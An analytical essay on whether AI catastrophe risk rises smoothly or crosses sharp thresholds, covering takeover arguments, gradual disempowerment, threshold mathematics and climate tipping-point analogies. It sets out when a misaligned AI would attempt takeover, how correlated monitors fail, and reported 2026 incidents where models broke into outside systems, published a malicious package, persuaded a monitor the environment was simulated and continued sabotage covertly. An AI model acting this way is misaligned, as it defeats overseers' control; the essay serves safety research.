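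Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this the central difficulty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist having its goals changed until a certain point, after which it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". An online supplement to the book, reproduced in the discussion of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains that developers can therefore test their methods only before that point, although the methods have to work after it.

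The supplement compares testing an AI before it can take over to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob's good behaviour in front of townspeople who can still throw him out is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could simulate an opportunity to take over, or try to predict the AI's choice from its internal states. Both approaches rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works and how that changes as it grows more capable, and the first real test of the theory could be fatal. Yudkowsky made the same point earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, about the first really dangerous try.

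As with the levee, a steady rise in capability, without any jump, can still take the world past the point where failure can't be undone. But the argument requires the new situation to differ from earlier ones in a way that matters. One commenter on Barak's post objects that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Another replies that the AI's incentives differ, since a misaligned AI has little reason to rebel until it can win.

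### How long a misaligned AI would wait

A simple calculation shows when that incentive produces a sharp threshold. Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation at a. It attempts a takeover once

q > a

where q is its chance of success. If q rises smoothly with capability, the expected harm from takeover stays at zero until q reaches a. It then jumps to a times the harm of a successful takeover, and climbs with q from there.

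An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to gain from cooperating, so it may try to take control even when it will probably fail. If it makes its first attempt at a 5% chance of success, people will have a failed attempt to learn from 95% of the time. If an AI instead waits until its chance of success is 90%, they will have one only 10% of the time. Even if capability grows smoothly, the risk of losing control jumps to 5% at the first attempt in one case and to 90% in the other.

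Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, thinks it unlikely that a model would want power, identify with later models, and hide its aims for several generations until one of them could act. A commenter asks what would happen if scheming models were perfectly allied, so that each was just as happy for a successor to take over as to do so itself. Such models could wait for a better chance. Rival models would have more reason to act early, which would give people a warning, as would an attempt by a model that overestimated its chances.

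### What weaker systems can teach

Barak expects many increasingly large failures before any AI could cause a global catastrophe. Developers already give models longer and more responsible tasks, and different skills reach superhuman levels at different times. To give no warning, a model that still makes mistakes in its ordinary work would have to hide its intentions perfectly. Barak accepts that people might explain the failures away, but thinks they would then have missed many chances rather than had only one.

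One reply in the discussion describes how the warnings could stop too early. Suppose misaligned AIs can reliably hide their intentions above capability X, and can take over at a much higher capability Y. Researchers can then study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The schemers that researchers catch may also be unlike the ones they miss, because the ones they catch were bad at hiding. Barak's case is strongest if X and Y are close together, or if AIs never learn to hide reliably.

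Collier's September 2025 book review, *More Was Possible*, argues that the claim that we have only one chance makes sense only if AI progress is radically discontinuous. Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on a fast takeoff. He seems right that gradual progress doesn't remove the point where failure becomes final. But it does make the last AI before that point very similar to the first one after it, which improves the odds that safety methods carry over from one to the other. The book's confident prediction of disaster depends heavily on those odds.

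According to a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier also expects a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. People working with AI in that range could change the outcome. Lawfare similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The other two are how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would win.

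### Other AI systems and the access people grant

Collier criticises the book for assuming a single superintelligence that other systems can't monitor or counter. Several AIs checking one another would make takeover harder, but less so if they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about layered safety measures in general. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of those actions get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 5% get through. Models trained on similar data by similar methods could easily share blind spots.

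The point of no return also depends on what people let AI do. A model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to seize power than an equally capable one that runs factories, manages computer networks and commands weapons. Developers and governments could therefore delay that point by giving AI less access to such systems.

AI systems' access can be hard to withdraw. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, the collective system could stop them from reversing the change. In that case, delegation has a tipping point that people could pass without any new advance in capability.

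### A steep but gradual rise

Greenblatt's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (Redwood Research) gives three reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. More capable AI is more likely to be seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, partly because it can do more reasoning that people cannot read. People also give it more work, wider access and less supervision. If it tries to escape control or gain power, it is more likely to succeed.

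Because these causes act together, Greenblatt expects risk to rise rapidly around the time AI can replace large fractions of human cognitive work. The following guesses assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment.

| Capability of the AI | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Speeds up AI research threefold | 0.25% |
| Speeds up AI research tenfold | 5% |
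| Just able to automate AI research fully | 25% |

The risk could rise this steeply because several probabilities multiply together, as in multi-step attacks. If the risk were the product of three equal probabilities, each would only have to rise from 14% to 37% and then to 63% to produce these figures. Greenblatt didn't derive the figures this way, and the real factors may not be equal or independent.

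If the three levels are equally far apart, the guesses closely fit a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 30%. Most of the rise spans 1.4 times the distance between neighboring levels. That would be about a generation and a half if the levels are one model generation apart, and more than four generations if they are three apart. A higher ceiling would spread the rise out further. The guesses describe a rise that is neither sudden nor very gradual, but Greenblatt calls them very uncertain, so they can't settle how sharp the threshold is.

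Greenblatt also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, which would give developers time to act. That order is less certain if AI keeps reasoning in text that people can read, because misalignment might then become plausible only when AI is already very capable and widely used. Greenblatt thinks overall risk would be much lower in that case.

### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

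In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the takeover account the decisive hypothesis and proposes a second, accumulative hypothesis. In the decisive version, one superintelligence causes the catastrophe by gaining computing power, using it to become more capable, and spreading through connected systems faster than anyone can respond. In the accumulative version, many AI systems cause smaller harms that add up and worsen one another. Society becomes less able to recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

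Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made disinformation has destroyed public trust, household devices are easy to hack, mass surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots spread, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

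Loss of control can build up gradually and still end abruptly. In Kasirzadeh's account, the causes build up over years and eventually cross critical thresholds, like a glass shattering under increasing pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly defines gradual loss of control as accumulated damage followed by a critical event.

Risk can rise smoothly even when the outcome is abrupt, because the risk curve shows expected harm. Suppose society faces one large shock a year and collapses if the shock exceeds its resilience. If shock sizes vary widely, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the yearly chance of collapse is 0.25% at a resilience of 6, 1.8% at 4 and 13.5% at 2. Collapse would be sudden whenever it came, but the risk would rise smoothly as resilience fell. If every shock were instead between 2.9 and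 3.1 in size, the risk would go from zero to certainty as resilience fell from 3.1 to 2.9. The shape of the curve depends on how much the shocks vary, which Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't specify.

The main objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the rapid global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic did show that damage can spread, but most economies recovered, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent. A second objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring them for signs of an approaching threshold, but nobody has yet shown which signs would give reliable warning.

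### Christiano's two endings

Christiano, who argued for a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky, also thinks the last stage of losing control could be sudden. *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with AI that pursues whatever people can measure. Companies optimise profit, police forces optimise reported safety, and officials optimise the appearance of success. At first people correct the measures when they go wrong. As the systems become too complex to understand, the corrections also depend on AI, and human intentions have less and less influence. People may never agree on when things went wrong, partly because many are getting richer.

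The second part of Christiano's account adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training can favour such systems, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave helpfully while that serves them. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and the AI systems' incentives change. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off a rapid chain of failures. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders might discover one day that automated forces ignore their orders.

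Correcting small failures could also reduce the warning of larger ones. Christiano notes that if developers are good at fixing minor problems early, there may be no medium-sized failures to convince people that the larger risk is real. Barak's many shots would then produce plenty of minor failures but perhaps none large enough to stop the race.

### Disempowerment without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if every AI does what its user asks. It starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states currently need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, so companies have strong reasons to provide what people want. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens leverage even where elections are weak.

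AI could remove that need. Companies that replace workers gain an advantage over those that don't, and workers lose income and bargaining power. A state that raises its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, while automated police and armies make protest less effective. In culture, AI can create and spread ideas that no longer have to benefit people to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce one another. Rich AI companies can lobby governments and sway public opinion to allow more automation. Attempts to protect people can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government supports unemployed workers with money from AI companies, people keep an income but become dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. People could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, and eventually they might be unable to secure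 even food or land.

Such a process need not have a steep section, but it would reach a tipping point when people no longer had enough influence to reverse it. They might easily miss that point. In an illustrative model in the paper, wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before AI can do all the work, so wage data would look encouraging for much of the transition.

The argument has gaps, since people could keep some influence by owning shares in AI companies, and AI that reliably served them could help them notice the danger and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would still punish companies and countries that kept people in charge. They also cite oil-rich states as evidence that governments become less accountable when they don't need taxes. That supports their claim that people would lose political influence, but some of those governments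 provide generously for their citizens, so losing influence doesn't have to lead to poverty.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out resistance. People organise, form political movements and reject technologies, which could slow or reverse the decline. The objection is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit's group discusses protest and regulation at length and explains why they might fail, though neither account shows that resistance would fail.

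Resistance could also make the transition less smooth. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change caused by people expecting a technological threshold. In a bank run, similarly, a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to. Fear of AI takeover could cause a political crisis even if AI capability was still rising steadily and no takeover was possible yet.

### Misbehaviour in 2026

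In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error by the testers had left them connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described the internet as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, recognised much more often that the system was real. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found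 no attempt by the model to hide evidence, coordinate with other AIs or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident that summer, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another, in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Small failures have therefore come before any large one, as Barak predicted, and Anthropic has changed its training, tests and monitoring in response.

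A reckless model is likely to make mistakes early, before it is powerful enough to win. A model planning a treacherous turn would avoid such mistakes while it waited for that power. The incidents are therefore good evidence that harm from recklessness can begin small, but much weaker evidence that a deliberate takeover would begin small.

Even these failures were easy to miss. One happened in January 2026, but an earlier search overlooked it and Anthropic found it only in August. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, and it recognised the misalignment only after a deeper investigation. Its pre-release tests had never combined mixed evidence about whether a situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic could add that test afterwards, but developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world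 and then repeat the test with a better model.

Mythos 5 also shows how an AI can mislead another AI that is monitoring it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Other safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, would have caught the attack, so different kinds of checks can still help.

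Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. The table lists how often each model took a severely harmful action in a hacking test, and how often it tried to leave its restricted environment in separate coding tests.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
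| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neither column rises steadily with newer models, and training choices probably explain part of the variation. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting boundaries but released another that staff found more usable. It now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. This suggests that misalignment doesn't depend on capability alone, though it doesn't contradict Greenblatt's other two reasons for risk to rise.

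The lower rates in the newest models could mean that training is working, or that the models behave better when they recognise a test. In the hacking test, every severely harmful run involved a model that correctly believed at least part of the situation was fake. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Its most concerning behaviour appeared only during later use inside the company. When the AI Security Institute placed it partway through sabotage, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors did, usually covertly.

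Comparing how models behave in tests and in monitored real work would help distinguish between the two explanations. If misbehaviour falls in both as models improve, training is probably making them safer, but if it falls only in tests, the models may be learning to behave well when they are being tested. The comparison can include only the misbehaviour that monitors detect, and Anthropic expects such monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

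## Do many separate danger thresholds add up to a smooth curve?

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control may each have a threshold, but probably not at the same level of capability. Aggregate risk, the total expected harm from all AI dangers, can therefore rise almost smoothly even if the risk from each danger jumps at its threshold. This happens only if there are enough jumps, none is too large, the thresholds are far enough apart, and crossing one doesn't bring the others closer.

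### Adding up the steps

Suppose danger comes from several separate domains, and domain i adds an expected loss Lᵢ once capability C reaches Tᵢ. Before that it adds nothing. The total is

R(C) = sum of Lᵢ over all domains with Tᵢ ≤ C

If there are n domains with the same loss L, this becomes

R(C) = n × L × F(C)

where F(C) is the share of thresholds at or below C. Each threshold raises F by 1/n, so the steps shrink as n grows. With many scattered thresholds the total approaches a smooth curve, which is steepest where the thresholds lie closest together.

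If ten domains each add 10 units of harm when they reach their thresholds, and those thresholds fall at model generations 1 through 10, total harm rises by 10 units per generation until it reaches 100. It takes eight generations to go from 10% to 90% of the maximum, even though each domain adds its harm all at once.

The steps smooth out if each threshold is wide enough. If the harm in each domain follows a logistic curve 2.2 generations wide, the slope of total harm varies by less than 1% in the middle of the range. If each curve is only 0.44 generations wide, the steps are still easy to see, and the slope peaks at two and a half times its average.

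Real thresholds would not be so evenly spaced. If ten thresholds fall at random over ten generations, there is a 60% chance that at least one generation crosses three or more of them. Adding domains smooths the curve only slowly. Halfway along the range, the share of thresholds crossed typically differs from one half by 16 percentage points with ten domains, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. The number of AI dangers that could cause a catastrophe is probably closer to ten than to 1,000. Dividing cyberattacks into 100 subtypes would make the total smoother only if the subtypes had different thresholds.

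### One domain that outweighs the rest

Now suppose the domain at 6 does 100 units of harm and each of the other nine does one. Total harm is 5 just before capability reaches 6, and 105 just after. That step accounts for 92% of the harm from all ten domains.

The largest jump, as a share of the total, is the worst domain's loss divided by the sum of all the losses. Adding small domains barely changes that share. If the domains are ranked from most to least harmful and each is half as harmful as the one before it, the worst accounts for about half the total whether there are ten domains or 1,000.

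### Thresholds that bunch together

Better general capability makes models more dangerous in every domain at once, but that alone does not make the total risk jump. In the ten-domain example, every domain depends on the same capability scale, and the total still rises gradually because the domains' thresholds are at different points on that scale.

The thresholds bunch together if all the domains depend on the same missing capability. Suppose no domain becomes dangerous until models can work for a week without supervision, and they reach that point at 6. The five domains with earlier thresholds now become dangerous at 6, along with the one whose threshold was already 6. Total harm jumps from 0 to 60, then rises by 10 per generation as before. Reliable recovery from mistakes could be a shared bottleneck because nearly every long task needs it, but skill at laboratory work couldn't be, since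 most cyberattacks don't require it.

### How a cascade starts

So far, crossing one threshold has had no effect on the others. The sociologist Granovetter studied what happens when it does in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and the riot grows until it includes all 100.

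Replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01. In symbols, if r is the share of people rioting and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are at or below r, then

r at the next step = F(r now)

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Each new rioter adds to the pressure on everyone else, so an even spread of thresholds no longer guarantees a gradual response.

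A wider spread of thresholds can even cause the jump. Granovetter gave the crowd thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation grows to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100, because enough people now have low thresholds to set off the rest.

Such outcomes are hard to predict from averages. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 51% of them will produce one rioter or none. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to who is in the crowd, perhaps because someone who joins by chance can fill a gap between thresholds.

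AI dangers could set one another off in a similar way. Criminals who use AI to steal a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, which makes biological misuse easier. An AI that is good at breaking into computers also has a better chance of escaping human control. Suppose each threshold crossed lowers all the remaining ones by k generations. In the ten-domain example, the threshold originally at j then moves to

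1 + (j − 1)(1 − k)

With k = 0.5, the last domain becomes dangerous at 5.5 instead of 10. With k = 0.9, all ten domains become dangerous within 0.9 of a generation, and with k = 1 they become dangerous simultaneously. Moderate interaction therefore makes the total rise more steeply, but the total jumps only when k is close to the distance between neighbouring thresholds.

The table compares these cases, with harm as a percentage of its maximum.

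| Capability | Ten equal domains | One domain 100 times worse | Shared bottleneck at 6 | Interaction, k = 0.5 | Interaction, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | 96 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 80 | 98 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A gap between thresholds permanently stops the riot in Granovetter's model, but it would only delay an AI cascade as long as capability keeps rising. If k = 1 and the threshold at 2 moves to 2.5, one domain becomes dangerous at capability 1 and the other nine become dangerous together at 1.5.

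Interactions can also slow the rise in risk. An early disaster might persuade governments and companies to improve their defences against other dangers. If each crossing raised the remaining thresholds by half a generation, the last domain would become dangerous at generation 14.5. Nobody has measured k for AI, and it isn't obvious whether it is positive or negative.

### Smooth learning from sudden skills

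Language models provide a real example of many jumps adding up to a smooth total. Their pretraining loss falls along a power law, a curve on which each doubling of scale removes the same percentage of the loss that further scaling could still remove. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this happens because models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th quantum is useful in a share of cases proportional to

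k^−(α+1)

then the loss that remains after a model has learned n quanta comes from all the later ones. Adding up their shares gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a power law.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but at different times, so the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

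The order of learning helps explain this. With the α of 0.4 used in the experiment, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, the tenth most common 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. Networks learn the most common subtasks first, so the biggest steps come early and the later ones are too small to notice. AI danger may well come in the opposite order, with the smallest steps first. Fraud takes less capability than engineering a pandemic and does far less damage, so the steps could get larger as models improve.

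In real language models, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting such a token depends on several quanta. This pattern fits their theory, but it would also appear if models learned each skill gradually.

A later paper, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), tracked the loss on individual examples instead of the average, and split it further by the direction in which the model's parameters moved. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves showed when the model learned each digit position. Splitting the loss by direction also showed when it learned to carry.

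Wang, Yang and colleagues ran the largest test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and found that the drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Combining one typical drop with the spread of learning times closely reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. This held when they varied the training time, the amount of data or the size of the model. The calculation is the same as adding up ten overlapping danger curves, but learning a token is different from learning a skill, and each fitted curve captures only the main drop in a token's loss.

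The original theory is too simple in other ways. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent. Models tend to learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, according to research cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). The total loss is still smooth, so some dependence between thresholds doesn't rule out a smooth total.

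These results are strong evidence that many separate thresholds can add up to a smooth curve in practice, but much weaker evidence about AI danger. Michaud and colleagues averaged over about 10 million tokens, none of which had much effect on the average. In a sum of AI dangers, a catastrophe in one domain could outweigh everything else.

### The dispute over a planetary tipping point

In a closer parallel, ecologists have debated whether all the ecosystems on land could change abruptly together, as a single lake or forest can under pressure. *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (Brook, Ellis and colleagues, 2013) argues that they probably couldn't, because ecosystems respond differently, the pressures on them vary from place to place, and the links between continents are weak. For example, where habitat loss has a threshold, it usually comes when 10–30% of the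 original habitat is left, but the exact point depends on the species and the landscape. Brook and colleagues estimate that up to four-fifths of ecosystems have already shifted abruptly because of people. They expect the global total to change fairly steadily because these shifts happened in different places over thousands of years.

They also describe possible exceptions. Coral reefs seem to have vanished suddenly across the world about 200 million years ago, probably because carbon dioxide made the oceans warmer and more acidic everywhere. Strong links between distant places can also spread damage. Farms in the western United States fed migrating snow geese, whose growing numbers then stripped Arctic ecosystems thousands of kilometres away.

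Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, replied that the planet has tipped before, though rarely. Those changes came from processes that already connected the whole Earth, not from weakly linked local ecosystems. This doesn't refute most of Brook's argument about ecosystems, but it means that adding up local thresholds can miss the most important danger. Lenton and Williams also note that evolutionary innovations triggered some past global changes. A new AI capability arguably resembles such an innovation more than a slow loss of habitat.

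AI also lacks some of the variety that Brook and colleagues rely on. A developer can release the same model to most of the world on the same day, and the internet connects computers far more closely than winds and oceans connect forests. Defences still differ a great deal between companies and countries, so their responses would vary even under the same pressure.

Thresholds rarely show up in field data, even within a single type of ecosystem. Hillebrand et al. (2020) re-examined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. Only three showed a pattern consistent with a threshold, and none had responses that fell into two separate groups, as they might if ecosystems were switching between two states.

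But the same researchers simulated data with built-in thresholds, and their tests often missed these thresholds when the data were noisy or the thresholds were in different places. Lade et al. (2021) replied that particular ecosystems show plenty of evidence of thresholds, and that pooling many cases can hide them. Both groups could be right, because scattered thresholds add up to a smooth total. Counts of AI-assisted cyberattacks have the same problem. They combine thousands of different targets, so we can't tell much from steady growth in the yearly total about whether one kind of attack has a threshold.

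### Which conditions hold for AI?

Total AI risk would rise smoothly if many domains contributed similar amounts of harm, their thresholds were several model generations apart, and crossing one threshold did little to lower the others. It would also rise smoothly if a few domains accounted for most of the risk, but the risk in each grew gradually over a wide range of capability.

Ordinary cybercrime comes closest to meeting the first set of conditions. Targets differ enormously in value and security, and no single break-in adds much to the total. Shared software is an exception, because one flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of organisations at once. An attack that shut down power grids across several countries would also add far more harm in one step than ordinary thefts do. Everyday cyber harm should therefore rise fairly smoothly with capability, but that trend is a poor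 guide to the risk of a cyber catastrophe.

Biological risk is probably too large for the separate thresholds to average out. One engineered pandemic could do more harm than every other kind of misuse combined, so the total risk would largely follow the curve for biological risk. Would-be attackers have very different levels of skill, which should spread that curve's rise over a wider range of AI capability. How much wider is unknown, because the laboratory trial with novices tested only models from mid-2025.

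The threshold for loss of control is the hardest to smooth out by averaging it with others. A permanent takeover could be at least as bad as a pandemic, and an AI attempting a takeover would benefit from hacking, planning and persuasion all at once. Greenblatt's very uncertain guesses still suggest that this threshold is fairly wide.

Suppose biological risk and loss of control each account for 45% of expected catastrophic harm, and eight smaller domains share the remaining 10%. If the two main thresholds are each half a generation wide and lie three generations apart, expected harm rises in two large jumps, however smoothly the other eight add up. If they are each four generations wide, together they never add more than about 14% of the total in one generation. Researchers would learn more about which case is closer to the truth by measuring those two curves than by adding domains to the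 list.

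## Can AI danger be charted the way climate science charts tipping points?

Climate scientists also study many dangers that depend on one rising quantity, global temperature, and some of those dangers may arrive suddenly. They chart these dangers in two ways. One is a list of the parts of the Earth that could tip, with a temperature range for each. The other is a diagram that shades whole categories of risk from white to purple as the temperature rises.

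### Tipping elements

A tipping element is a large part of the Earth system, at least roughly 1,000 km across, that can shift into a different state once warming passes some level. Timothy Lenton and colleagues drew up the first major list of them in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008). Its nine entries included the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Indian summer monsoon.

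Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) revised the list in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. To qualify, a change had to become self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming and have substantial effects. They found nine elements that matter to the whole planet and seven that matter regionally. Their best estimates of the thresholds are 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures for the Greenland ice sheet (range 0.8 to 3°C) and 6.3°C for Arctic winter sea ice (range 4.5 to 8.7°C). The sea ice would disappear within about 10 to 100 years, but the ice sheet would probably take around 10,000, so passing a tipping point need not cause sudden change on a human timescale.

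The revised list leaves out Arctic summer sea ice, which was on the 2008 list. The ice is shrinking in proportion to cumulative emissions, and its feedbacks seem too weak to keep the loss going if warming stopped. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also leave out systems with many small tipping points at different temperatures, such as methane frozen into sediments, because their total effect stays roughly proportional to warming.

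The latest *Global Tipping Points Report* (2025) covers society and technology as well as the climate. A newer review, described in The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*, builds on one of the report's chapters and concludes that global temperatures must eventually return to about 1°C above pre-industrial levels. This could help because some slow-changing parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, may survive a short period above their thresholds.

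### Burning embers

The shaded diagram, known as a burning ember, comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020) trace its history in *Burning Embers*. The IPCC published the first one in 2001, with a bar for each of five "reasons for concern": threatened ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total global damage, and large-scale singular events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

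In the current version, white means that scientists can't detect any harm and attribute it to climate change. Yellow means moderate risk, where they can detect harm and attribute it to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red means a high risk of severe and widespread harm. Purple means very high risk, including harm that is irreversible or that people can't adapt to.

Experts decide where the colours change. For many years they did this by discussion, without documenting the process well, and critics questioned whether another group would have drawn the same diagram. The IPCC's 2019 report on land used a more formal method:

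1. The team collected evidence from over 300 articles in a shared database and agreed on what each risk level meant. Harm to fewer than a million people, for example, counted as moderate.
2. Eight experts separately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the temperature at each colour change, with reasons.
3. They saw one another's answers without names and could revise their own.
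4. They discussed each colour change with a facilitator until they agreed.

Since 2014 the IPCC has also stated its confidence in each transition. High confidence requires robust evidence and strong agreement among studies. Experts can often raise their confidence by widening the transition, so they have to balance precision against confidence.

The transitions have mostly moved to lower temperatures. In 2001 the IPCC put the transition to high risk from large-scale singular events at about 5.5°C. By 2018 it had lowered this to below 2°C, partly because of new evidence that ice sheets had shrunk in past periods no more than 2°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Other transitions hardly moved, and the one for extreme weather rose slightly between the fourth and fifth assessments. A shift of more than 3.5°C in 17 years suggests that early diagrams can be badly wrong even when the hazard has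 been studied for decades.

The IPCC describes climate risk both as sharp thresholds and as a continuous rise. Its Sixth Assessment Report identifies up to 15 candidate tipping elements, while its ember diagrams combine such events in one bar that changes colour gradually. The two descriptions are compatible because several sudden changes at different temperatures can produce a gradual rise in total risk.

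A blurred colour change in a burning embers diagram can mean either that danger rises gradually or that experts are unsure where a sharp threshold lies. An expert who expects severe harm to increase evenly between 2°C and 4°C would draw the same ember as one who expects it to arrive all at once, at a temperature equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A gradually rising forecast is ambiguous in the same way.

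### Should scientists talk about tipping points?

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "tipping point" does more harm than good. They object first that it covers very different things, from melting ice sheets to the adoption of electric cars. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible but slow, while summer sea-ice loss seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

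They also question whether every tipping element has a tipping point. Armstrong McKay's team put the threshold for collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat northwards, anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming. The range could be this wide because nobody has located the threshold yet, but in some climate models the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions, so no single level of warming separates the two outcomes. Similarly, in Zhao's experiments with small language models, which copies learned to add depended on the random seed.

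Kopp and colleagues argue that people mistake negotiated policy targets for physical limits. The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal is a benchmark for limiting cumulative harm, yet journalists and even scientists write of "the 1.5°C tipping point". If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens, the public may stop believing later warnings. Kopp and colleagues prefer to speak of "potential surprises" and stress that every fraction of a degree matters.

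Kopp and colleagues' claim that the term "tipping point" encourages fear and paralysis has less support. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought the problem was. Kopp and colleagues present the term's effects on the public as hypotheses to test.

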